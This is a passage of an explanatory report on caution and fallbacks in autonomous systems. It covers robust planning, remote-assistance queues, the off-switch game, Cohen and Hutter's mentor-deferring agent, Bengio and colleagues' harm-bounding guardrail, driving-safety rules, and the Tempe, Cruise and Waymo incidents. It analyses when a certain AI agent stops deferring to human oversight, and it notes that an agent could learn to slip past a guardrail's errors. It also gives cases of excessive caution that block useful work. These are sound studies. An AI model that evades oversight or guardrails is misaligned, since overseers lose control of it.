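1 + 0.5% × 100 = 1.5,

and the break-even probability rises from 1% to 1.5%. An object with a 1.2% probability of being a person would justify braking if stopping were harmless, but not here.

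The risk of stopping may also be uncertain. In the earlier case, the probability of a person lay between 0.1% and 1.5%, and maximin expected utility made the car brake. If the probability that stopping causes harm lies between 0.1% and 2%, the highest expected loss is 1.5 for proceeding and 3 for stopping, so the same rule makes the car proceed. Planning for the worst case favours the fallback only if engineers have good evidence that the fallback is safe.

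Many control methods assume there is evidence that the fallback works. In *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026) combine a learned controller with an older one that provably reaches a goal and stays there, though inefficiently. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the combination also reaches the goal and stays there. The proof does not show that the system avoids harm on the way.

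Recovery RL and SAILR switch to a backup for different reasons. Recovery RL switches when the estimated probability of a future violation exceeds a fixed threshold. SAILR switches only if the proposed action has a sufficiently higher estimated cost than the backup's action. SAILR's comparison is safer when the backup is imperfect, because a fixed threshold can replace a risky action with an even riskier one. The quality of the backup can also matter. When Gaus and colleagues changed their simulated robot's backup from waiting safely to driving straight on, collisions and costs rose substantially.

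### When too many systems ask at once

Asking a person works only while someone is free to answer. Suppose a fleet's cars send 60 requests a minute to a control room that can handle 50. The queue grows by 10 a minute, so after half an hour 300 requests are waiting. A new request then waits 300/50 = 6 minutes. If demand falls to 40 requests a minute at that point, clearing the queue takes another half hour.

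Delays start before demand reaches capacity because requests arrive unevenly. In the simplest queueing model, with one desk, random arrivals and random handling times, the average time from request to answer is 1/(capacity − demand). If the desk can handle 50 requests a minute, the average is 12 seconds when 45 arrive each minute and one minute when 49 do, though demand has risen by less than a tenth.

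Events that make one car's estimates uncertain often affect the whole fleet, so an average month may not show what happens when many cars need the fallback at once. A power cut can turn off every traffic light in a district, as one did in San Francisco while driverless taxis were operating there. Cars that stop and wait also block one another and anyone coming to help.

The threshold for asking should therefore depend on the length of the queue. Suppose each minute of waiting has a loss of 0.2, so a six-minute wait has a loss of 1.2. A car that could proceed at an expected loss of 0.8 should do so, even if the operator's answer would certainly be right. When capacity is short, operators should first take the requests where their answer would reduce the expected loss most per minute of work, which may not be the requests with the lowest confidence. For example, a car stopped on a railway crossing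 should get help before one moving at walking pace near a parked van, even if the second car has lower confidence.

### Worst cases over a sequence of decisions

So far, each choice has stood alone, but a car makes thousands of connected choices on every trip. Engineers model such problems as a Markov decision process. The system is in some state s and takes an action a, which has an immediate loss and leads to a new state with certain probabilities. A robust Markov decision process replaces those probabilities with an ambiguity set P(s, a) for each state and action. The lowest worst-case total loss from state s is

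V(s) = min over a of { loss(s, a) + max over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) × V(s′) },

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. A computer can work backwards from the end of the trip, applying the formula at each state.

The formula uses the worst-case probabilities at each step separately, so the worst cases compound. Suppose a route has ten junctions. According to records, the crash probability averages at most 0.5% per junction, though it could be as high as 3% at any one of them. Assuming 3% at every junction gives a 1 − 0.97^10 = 26% chance of a crash on the trip, but the highest chance consistent with the records is about 5%. The system may therefore reject a route whose risk is acceptable under every assumption that fits the evidence.

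The worst cases assumed at different steps can also contradict each other. If a steady crosswind blows from an unknown direction, the plan assumes that it pushes the car left near the left kerb and right near the right kerb, although a steady wind cannot do both. Ambiguity sets that link the steps would avoid this, but the backward calculation relies on treating each step separately.

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) also object that robust methods of this kind assume engineers know the approximate probabilities in every state. To learn them, the system would have to visit every state, including the disastrous ones it is supposed to avoid. Cohen and Hutter also cite experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which an extreme worst-case method did more harm than good.

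### Caution that shrinks with learning

A system with a fixed ambiguity set stays equally cautious however much it learns. Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, let the set shrink as evidence accumulates. Their agent assigns probabilities to several types of environment and updates them by Bayes' rule. The set's radius is a constant times the entropy of those probabilities, which is highest when all types seem equally likely and zero when the agent is certain. They prove that the agent's worst-case value lies between that of an agent whose set stays at its largest and the average value achievable with full knowledge of the environment.

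Their example is a bridge that an agent can cross by sprinting, at a cost of 1, or by crawling, at a cost of 20. Reaching the far side earns 100 and falling loses 1,000. Crawling always succeeds, while sprinting succeeds only if conditions are benign. If c is the agent's confidence that they are, the expected value of each action is

- sprint: −1 + 100c − 1,000 × (1 − c) = 1,100c − 1,001
- crawl: −20 + 100 = 80.

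The values of sprinting and crawling are equal at c = 1,081/1,100, or 98.3%. The cautious agent also switches from crawling to sprinting at that confidence, so its ambiguity set doesn't affect the choice. The set adds the same probability of falling to both actions, even though crawling is supposed to be safe, and so lowers both values equally. At 85% confidence, both fall by about 465, to −531 for sprinting and −385 for crawling. Ganguly and Křetínský note that the size of the set would matter if the two actions faced different ambiguity. If the set applied only to sprinting, the agent would keep crawling until its confidence reached about 99.8%.

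Ganguly and Křetínský measure the distance between distributions by how far probability has to move from one outcome to another. A worst case based on relative entropy, in Hansen and Sargent's form, cannot give any probability to an outcome that the estimate puts at zero. Reweighting recorded cases has the same limit. In an example where the estimate gave a catastrophe zero probability, the relative-entropy worst case left it at zero, while the worst case under Ganguly and Křetínský's measure raised it to 40%.

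The method is vulnerable to overconfidence because the agent's caution depends on its own confidence. If the agent wrongly becomes certain that conditions are benign, its ambiguity set disappears. Ganguly and Křetínský's convergence proof assumes that the true type of environment is on the agent's list and that the agent keeps seeing evidence that distinguishes the types. They have not yet tested the method at scale.

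### Probing and the value of waiting

Observation alone may not show which model is wrong. Banerjee and Goan (2026), in *Breaking the Epistemic Trap*, describe a robot that has a loose wheel and drifts off its path. The robot may have misjudged its position, or its wheels may not be working as expected. It needs to know how the wheels behave to work out its position, and vice versa.

In one severe test on a simulated two-legged walker, hiding some of its sensors reduced performance by 19%, and changing how its body responded reduced it by 27%. Both together reduced it by 77%, compared with 46% if the two losses had simply added up. The combined loss was clearly above the sum in only about 13% of the 120 configurations tested. Adding up separately measured risks can therefore underestimate their combined effect, although it usually didn't in this simulation.

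Banerjee and Goan propose that a robot in this position should probe, which means taking small actions whose results differ between the candidate explanations. The robot could shift its weight onto each wheel in turn. Their proposed policy maximises

task reward + α × information gained − λ × risk,

where α rises as the doubts become harder to separate. They point out that the models in their own experiment were frozen, and so could not have learned from a probe.

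A car can brake lightly before a bend to check whether the road is icy. Such a test is worthwhile if it is expected to prevent more loss than it causes.

This reduction in expected loss is called the value of information. In the first section, it was 0.45 for a car that could find out which of two probabilities was right. In Derner's version of this comparison, a robot should ask a question if the loss from asking plus the expected loss after the answer is less than the expected loss of the best immediate action.

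The car in the first section would have learned the answer for certain, but real information is seldom perfect. Suppose the probability that an object is a person is 0.8%, and slowing slightly would give the car a second look. The second look registers a person 90% of the time when there is one and 5% of the time when there isn't. By Bayes' rule, a positive result raises the probability to 12.7%, and the car brakes. A negative result lowers it to 0.085%, and the car proceeds. The expected loss has two parts:

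- braking after a positive result: 0.0568 × 1 = 0.057
- hitting a person the second look missed: 0.0008 × 100 = 0.080.

The total is about 0.14, compared with 0.8 for proceeding at once, so the car should slow down if doing so adds a loss of less than 0.66. Waiting may also make the fallback less effective. If braking after the second look came late enough to add a loss of 50 whenever the object was a person, the total would rise to 0.50, and the second look would reduce the loss by only 0.30.

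### Why a certain agent has no reason to defer

Letting a person decide is also a way of using information, namely what the person knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot wants to maximise a person's utility but doesn't know exactly what the person wants. It can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or let the person decide whether it may act. If u is the action's utility to the person, a rational person allows the action when u is positive and otherwise switches the robot off. The three options are then worth

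- acting: E[u]
- switching off: 0
- deferring: E[max(u, 0)],

where E is the average over the robot's beliefs about u. Deferring is never worse than the other two. Suppose the robot thinks u is 10 with a probability of 80% and −30 with a probability of 20%. Acting is worth 8 − 6 = 2, while deferring is worth 8, because the person will block the harmful action.

If the robot is certain that u is 2, acting and deferring are both worth 2, so any drawback to deferring, such as a chance of human error, makes acting better. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision 10% of the time. Deferring is then worth 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 to the certain robot, so it acts. For the uncertain robot, deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 30 × 0.1 = 6.6, compared with 2 for acting. It would stop deferring only if the person were wrong more than about 43% of the time.

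Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove a general version of this result. A robot always stays under the supervision of a fully rational person. If the person makes mistakes, the robot stays under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the person wants. A system that acts on a point estimate does not represent this uncertainty, so a designer cannot rely on it to ask for help when it should. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, as the 43% limit shows.

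Benavoli and colleagues add that people can seem less rational than they are. A person forced to choose between two options she cannot compare may choose differently each time. A robot that treats this inconsistency as error will assign less value to deferring to her.

### An agent that defers to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter designed an idealised agent that combines worst-case planning with deference. It starts with a list of possible models of the world and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step, it selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level β, then looks for the plan with the highest worst-case reward across those models. The table below shows an invented example with four models and the probability of harm each assigns to a proposed action.

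| Model | Probability of the model | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 0.3% |
| C | 12% | 0.8% |
| D | 3% | 20% |

With β = 95%, the agent considers A, B and C, and the worst case is a 0.8% chance of harm. With β = 99%, it must also consider D, and the worst case is 20%. A car that planned this way would proceed in the first case and brake in the second. The mean chance of harm is 0.83%, so the car would proceed if it maximized expected utility.

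An agent that plans for the worst explores very little, so it would learn slowly by itself. Cohen and Hutter therefore give it a mentor, who can choose actions on its behalf. At each step, the agent randomly picks a model of the world and a model of the mentor, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. It defers to the mentor if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

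Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring falls towards zero. They also prove that if an event has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to cause it. The designer doesn't have to describe the event in advance.

The proof pairs the true model of the world with a copy that is identical until the event happens and gives no reward ever after. As long as the event hasn't happened, no data can distinguish the two, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. If β is high enough, the agent always considers the copy, and any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or defers. The probability that it never causes the event first is at least

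1 − (1 − β)/(c × w),

where w is the initial probability of the true model and c is the ratio of the copy's probability to that of the true model. If both are 1%, a 95% guarantee requires a β of 99.9995%. If the agent first watched the mentor until w reached 50%, a β of 99.975% would be enough.

The result assumes that the true model and the mentor's way of choosing are both on the list, that rewards stay above some positive minimum, and that whether the event has happened can be computed within set limits. Ruling out a catastrophe altogether also requires that the mentor never cause it. The performance results hold only in the long run, with no limit on how long learning takes. Computing the probabilities is feasible only for very simple sets of models. Because the guarantee covers any new event, the system tends to avoid new actions, beneficial or harmful, until the mentor has tried them.

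### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to checking another system's actions. Its guardrail estimates an upper bound on the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and blocks the action if the bound is too high. The paper proves one bound for observations that are independent and come from the same distribution, and another that doesn't need this assumption.

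The first bound uses the model for which (probability of the model) × (probability of harm) is highest. In the table above, these products are 0.06%, 0.075%, 0.096% and 0.6%, so the guardrail uses model D's 20% probability of harm. With enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than the chosen model's figure. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. It requires that the true model have a positive initial probability and that no two models on the list be equivalent.

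The second bound keeps a model if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that model and all the more probable ones. The bound is then the highest probability of harm among the models kept. With α = 5%, model D is dropped because its probability of 3% is less than 5% of the combined 100%, and the bound is 0.8%. With α = 2%, D is kept and the bound is 20%.

The bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ if α is less than δ times the initial probability of the true model. For a 90% guarantee when that initial probability is 25%, α must be below 2.5%, so D stays in. In practice, nobody knows the true model's initial probability, because that requires knowing which model is true. With a thousand equally likely models, α must be below 0.01%, and the guardrail would keep many implausible models.

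Bengio and colleagues tested both bounds in a simulated game with ten actions and up to 25 rounds. The game ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a certain level, so the actions with the highest rewards were also the most dangerous. With a very small α, the second guardrail rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but kept rewards low. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the mean probability of harm. The first guardrail was also very cautious, although the game violated its assumption of independent observations.

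The limit on the risk allowed for each action matters as much as the bound on that risk. Even with perfect knowledge, a guardrail that allowed a 10% chance of an explosion in each round could let the chance of at least one explosion over 25 rounds reach 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93%.

Bengio and colleagues list several open problems, including how to limit this excess caution, compute the bound efficiently, and define harm precisely enough to estimate it. In practice, a neural network would have to approximate the probabilities, and it could be wrong. An agent trained to get its actions past the guardrail might learn to find the network's errors.

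## Driving: what caution prevents and what it costs

A car following another needs enough room to stop if the car ahead brakes suddenly. The harder it assumes the car ahead can brake, the larger the gap it must keep, so engineers can measure the effect of a worst-case assumption in metres. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives a formula for this gap. The formula is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules developed at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. The rules are meant to ensure that a self-driving car never causes a crash, although it may still be involved in crashes that others cause.

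### The price of a worst-case assumption

The smallest safe gap is

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_own) − v_f² / (2 × b_front),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's reaction time, and a is the most it might accelerate before reacting. The rear car then brakes at b_own or harder, and b_front is the hardest braking it expects from the front car. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

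Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to react, may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². It travels 10.25 m before braking and 55.1 m while braking, or 65.4 m in all. The table shows the required gap under three assumptions about the front car, and how many cars an hour one lane can carry if each car is 5 m long and keeps exactly that gap.

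| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 32.0 m | 1,940 |
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
| No limit (it could stop dead) | 65.4 m | 1,020 |

Assuming the front car can brake at 8 m/s² instead of 6 m/s² adds about 8 m to the gap and reduces the lane's capacity by 18%. The larger gap prevents a crash if the front car does brake at 8 m/s². With the smaller 32 m gap, and every other assumption as bad as the formula allows, the rear car would hit the stationary front car at about 8 m/s (18 mph).

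However, the rear car could also avoid that crash by braking at 4.7 m/s² instead of 4. Police in Tempe estimated that Uber's test vehicle could brake at an average of about 9 m/s² on the road where it killed a pedestrian. The extra 8 m is therefore needed only if three unlikely things happen together: the front car brakes very hard, the rear car accelerates until it reacts, and the rear car then brakes gently.

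Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that a higher b_front covers more of what other drivers might do but makes the car more defensive. With no limit on b_front, the car has to treat every moving vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. They want regulators to set the formula's values, so a regulator would in effect choose the car's ambiguity set.

When the gap becomes too small, RSS allows the car its reaction time, then requires it to brake at b_own or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Because the gap is safe just before each time this happens, the formula guarantees that the car never hits another from behind. The guarantee fails if the front car brakes harder than b_front or if the sensors do not detect that car.

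A formula is used because test driving cannot easily prove that crashes are rare enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours, or about 30 million miles at 30 mph. They think the public will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Checking that would take around 30 billion miles of driving, repeated after every change to the planning software.

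Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) also rules out some kinds of caution. For example, a car that changed lanes only when nobody else had to adjust would block traffic in most places, so RSS lets the car rely on reasonable reactions from other drivers. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts the approach to driving services that run partly outside the car.

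### The freezing robot problem

A robot can get stuck if its planning software assumes that others won't cooperate. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) studies this as the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the software rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours even though a workable path usually exists.

Suppose a robot 0.6 m wide is trying to pass between two people standing 3 m apart, and in its model each person can move up to 0.5 m towards the other every second. After 2.4 seconds, the gap could have shrunk to 0.6 m, the width of the robot. If the robot needs 3 seconds to reach the gap, a planner that guards against every possible movement will reject the route, even if both people intend to stand still.

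Better predictions of each person's movements help a robot in a sparse crowd. But Trautman showed that a robot can freeze even when it knows everyone's path exactly. If a row of people walks towards it shoulder to shoulder, their current paths leave no gap, although they would move apart to let it through. In one run, a robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

His solution was to predict the paths of the robot and the people together. The model starts with a probability distribution over each path, then lowers the probability of combinations in which two paths come too close. In the resulting prediction, everyone is likely to give way a little, and the robot follows the path predicted for it.

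Trautman tested the method over 488 runs in a busy dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. At densities near one person per square metre, the best version did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that expected no cooperation from other people behaved unsafely more than three times as often, partly because sudden evasive movements in a crowd are themselves risky.

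Cars have the same problem when they merge into dense traffic, turn across oncoming cars or meet another vehicle in a narrow street. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to software that predicts what others will do before considering what the car will do. The paper's planner generates many possible paths for the car and uses a learned model to simulate several ways others might react to each one. It then favours the paths with the lowest average penalty, which includes the risk of collision.

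Edging forward can be the best action under this method because the other driver's response shows whether she will yield. This is a form of the probing described in the previous section. In simulations, the planner was safer and more efficient than planners that predicted first and planned afterwards.

A car that expects others to react to it may rely on them to get out of its way. Mustafa and colleagues warn that this can make a planner too aggressive, and they consider several possible reactions to each path partly to prevent it. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes the trade-off. Worst-case planning needs only correct limits on how others can move, but it can make a robot freeze in a dense crowd. Planning from predictions is more efficient, but it can fail to prevent collisions when someone behaves in a way the model doesn't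 cover.

A compromise is to be strict only when the car's software is unsure. In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that safety filters with fixed limits cause premature braking and excessive yielding because they treat confident and doubtful decisions alike. Their filter becomes stricter as the members of an ensemble disagree more. They report a good balance of safety and efficiency at simulated junctions without traffic lights. Like any ensemble method, the filter could miss a mistake that all the members share.

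### What a fallback did to a planner's scores

*Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a simple fallback reduced the performance of a neural network that plans a car's path. The network scores 8,192 possible paths and picks the best. Whenever the network's uncertainty passed a threshold, the fallback replaced the chosen path with the closest of 20 predefined safe paths. These were the 20 paths with the best average scores.

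They tested the planner on recorded street scenes. It received 1.5 seconds of history and planned a path for the next four seconds. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The team tried four measures of uncertainty, and the fallback column shows results for one of them.

| Score | Planner alone | With fallback layer | With Centaur | Human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 98.4 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
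| Staying on the drivable area | 97.8 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| Time to collision | 93.9 | 98.9 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Progress | 86.5 | 10.4 | 85.9 | 87.5 |
| Overall | 90.3 | 65.3 | 92.6 | 94.8 |

The fallback improved all three safety scores but nearly stopped the car. With the other measures of uncertainty, progress was between 8.2 and 13.2. The overall score gives progress the same weight as time to collision, so a city that cared much less about delay would judge the fallback less harshly. However, the test covered only one crude fallback. A path that scores well on average across very different scenes is probably a short one. A fallback that slowed the car slightly might have kept more progress.

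False alarms may also have contributed. In a separate test, the best uncertainty measure detected 62.8% of failures, but the published figures imply that about two thirds of its alarms were false. This test can't directly explain the main result because the two results must come from different scenes or settings. The test counted 15.6% of scenes as complete failures with a score of zero, which is too many for a planner with an average score of 90.3.

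Centaur, the team's alternative, adjusts the network while the car is driving. It sorts 100 candidate paths into five directions, from sharp left to sharp right, and adds up the scores in each direction. Similar totals mean the network's prediction is uncertain. Centaur then uses the last four frames to make one small change to the part of the network that scores paths, so that the scores are more concentrated in one direction. This raised the safety scores almost as much as the fallback did and lowered progress by only 0.6 points.

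Centaur adjusts a driving network to make it more decisive, but a more decisive network can still be wrong. In one example, the network assigned high confidence to a bad path, and the adjustment didn't change which path it selected. On 229 difficult scenes, Centaur raised the overall score from 56.5 to 74.1, compared with 94.7 for human drivers. But on the 11 scenes that involved yielding, for example to pedestrians, the score fell from 71.6 to 59.3. Eleven scenes are too few to show that Centaur makes cars yield less, but the result is a reason to test whether it does.

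Sima and colleagues name two other limits: cars have little computing power to spare for training on the road, and the test was open-loop, meaning that the paths the planner chose had no effect on what happened next. An open-loop test can't show whether a car that hesitates will cause a queue or make the driver behind react badly.

### Tempe, 2018

The crash in Tempe shows what can happen when engineers try hard to avoid unnecessary braking. As the first section described, Uber's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as one. The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the vehicle's data:

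| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
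| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the object's previous positions, so it could not detect that the object was steadily crossing the road. The changing labels were a sign that the model was unreliable here, but the system treated each new label as certain.

At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 m from the point of collision and travelling at 45 mph. Gentle braking at 2.7 m/s², less than half the 7 m/s² that Uber allowed its system to use, would have stopped it in time. But the car would also have had to slow for other objects whose labels kept changing, and the crash data don't show how many of these it met on an ordinary drive.

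By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could avoid the pedestrian only by braking harder than Uber allowed. The system then delayed any braking for one second, a safeguard against false alarms that Uber called action suppression. Uber expected the human operator to take over during that second, but the system did not alert her when the delay started.

The car was then about 22 m from the pedestrian. Full braking would have stopped it in about 21 m, plus the distance it travelled in the fraction of a second that brakes take to build up pressure. Braking fully at once might not have prevented the collision, but the car would have hit her at a much lower speed. When the delay ended, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car only gradually, because Uber had designed it not to brake hard when that would only make a crash less severe. The car hit her at 39 mph.

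That design did not account for the benefit of a slower impact. Using the first section's table of losses, braking that only softens a collision is worthwhile when the probability of a collision is above about 1.7%, and by this stage a collision was almost certain.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements with its braking switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The real benefit could have been smaller, since Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

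Uber had some reason to worry about unnecessary braking. Its test vehicles had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle. The figures don't show whether sudden braking caused any of those collisions. After the fatal crash, Uber changed its system to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes and to brake as hard as allowed even when braking can only soften an impact. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on.

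### San Francisco, 2023

In October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco injured a pedestrian by carrying out its fallback, which was to pull over. A human-driven car had hit her and thrown her in front of the taxi, which belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

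In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the events from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering firm Exponent. The taxi pulled over to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. This is a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash but, despite the name, isn't necessarily the least risky option.

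The taxi's software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the taxi began to pull over, before remote staff could look at the scene. They connected within five seconds of the impact, when the taxi was already moving. It might have continued for up to 100 feet, but the trapped pedestrian made a wheel slip, and the software stopped the car in response.

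Suppose the first section's loss of 100 applies to moving with a person underneath, and its loss of 1 to waiting until a remote operator has looked. The taxi should then have pulled over only if the probability that someone was trapped was below 1%. The taxi had just hit something, and it had recognised a pedestrian directly ahead until 0.3 seconds before impact. Koopman argues that the software should have needed approval from remote staff before moving again. Exponent, too, concluded that an alert human driver would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

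The taxi's predictions had also been overconfident before the crash. While the pedestrian was crossing its lane, the taxi accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. It later predicted paths for her and the other car that were consistent with a collision between them, but the software didn't account for one. The other car hit her and threw her into the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the taxi reached her. Immediate braking would have avoided her, but the taxi braked only just before hitting her.

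Cruise's software took risks when slowing down would have had little downside, then followed a standard safety procedure when it should have stayed still, so the crash was not simply a case of too much caution.

### San Francisco, December 2025

The December 2025 power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's driverless taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when it operated fewer cars.

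The checks had worked in smaller outages, but this time requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars waiting for a reply added to the congestion. Waymo then paused its service and told its cars to pull over and park.

Waymo plans to send its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions with fewer checks. This is a better remedy than lowering the threshold for proceeding, because the information would explain why the signal is dark. The company's account doesn't give the number of requests, the length of the delays or how many cars were stuck. Without those figures, nobody outside Waymo can compare the disruption the checks caused with the crashes they may have prevented.

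### The response in 2026

On July 8, 2026, the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sent developers of driverless cars a letter describing a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency services (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency said that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases" and that it would meet the developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

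The letter named no companies or incidents. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) gives an example from Dallas, where local media reported that a Waymo car partly blocked fire engines' route to a burning apartment building. A car that stops in front of a fire engine may be following a cautious rule, but the delay can harm people its sensors cannot see. Other cars on NHTSA's list did the opposite, driving into scenes where they should have stopped or turned away.

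NHTSA announced in *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* that it has also begun to develop broader national performance standards for automated driving and to draft its first major safety guidance for developers since 2017. Remote assistance may need rules as well. Markey (2026), a US senator, found that companies' policies and the qualifications they require of remote staff vary widely, and in March he asked the agency to investigate the practice.

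A 2024 California law, Assembly Bill 1777, gives emergency services more direct control over driverless cars. From July 2026, police can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. Emergency officials can also tell companies to keep their cars out of an area. Such an order reaches the whole fleet at once and reduces the need for each car to recognise flares or smoke itself.

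For cars with human drivers, a federal standard is meant to limit both missed braking and false braking. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024, requires new cars to have automatic emergency braking. In the tests for missed braking, a car must avoid hitting a stopped, slower or braking vehicle, or a pedestrian. Some of the pedestrian tests are run in the dark.

In the tests for false braking, the car drives over a steel plate in the road or between two parked cars. Its automatic system must not add more than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) of deceleration to any braking by the driver. These tests can detect a system that always mistakes a steel plate for an obstacle, but they would almost certainly miss one that does so once in a thousand times. Across millions of cars, such a fault could cause many needless stops.

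The 2024 rule gave carmakers until September 2029 to comply, and an industry association challenged it in court in January 2025. The standard isn't among those NHTSA listed for revision in July 2026.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano and other Waymo researchers counted the crashes that the company's cars had while operating without a human driver, up to January 2025. Compared with estimates for human drivers in the same areas, the cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious or fatal injury and 92% fewer in which a pedestrian was injured.

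The study counted crashes regardless of who was at fault, so its total already includes any injury crashes in which the cars' cautious braking caused other drivers to run into them. Rear-end injuries are therefore unlikely to cancel out the overall benefit. But Waymo chose where the cars drove, and its researchers chose the human benchmark, so an independent analysis would be stronger evidence.

The comparison also can't show how much of the benefit comes from caution, because Waymo's cars also have sensors on all sides and no human driver who might be drunk or distracted. To isolate the effect of caution, researchers would have to compare similar cars with different thresholds for braking or asking for help. Crash counts also leave out most of the problems caution causes that are described in this section, such as a blocked ambulance or a queue at a dark junction.

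Deaths are harder to compare than injuries because they are rarer. Waymo reported more than 100 million driverless miles by the end of 2025. By the 3/n approximation from the section on calibration, 100 million miles without a fatal crash would show only that the rate is below about 3 per 100 million miles. The US road death rate is a little over 1 per 100 million miles driven, so showing that the cars do better would take about 250 million miles without a death.

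## Medical decisions: when neither treating nor waiting is the safe choice

A car can usually limit the harm from a mistake by slowing down, but a doctor often has no equivalent option. Treatment can injure a patient who doesn't have the disease, withholding it can kill one who does, and testing first may delay treatment too long. The cautious choice can therefore be to treat, to test or to do neither.

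### The treatment threshold

In 1975 the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how probable a disease has to be before treatment is worthwhile, assuming that no further test is available. Let B be the benefit of treatment to a patient who has the disease, H the harm to a patient who doesn't, and p the probability of the disease. The doctor should treat if

p × B > (1 − p) × H, which simplifies to p > H/(B + H).

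Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the same threshold as 1/(1 + B/H). If the benefit B is nine times the harm H, the threshold is 10%. The break-even probability in the first section follows the same formula. For the car, B is 99 and H is 1, so the threshold is 1%.

When the threshold for treatment is low, treating is the cautious choice. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two contrasting examples. Doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be almost certain of the diagnosis before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

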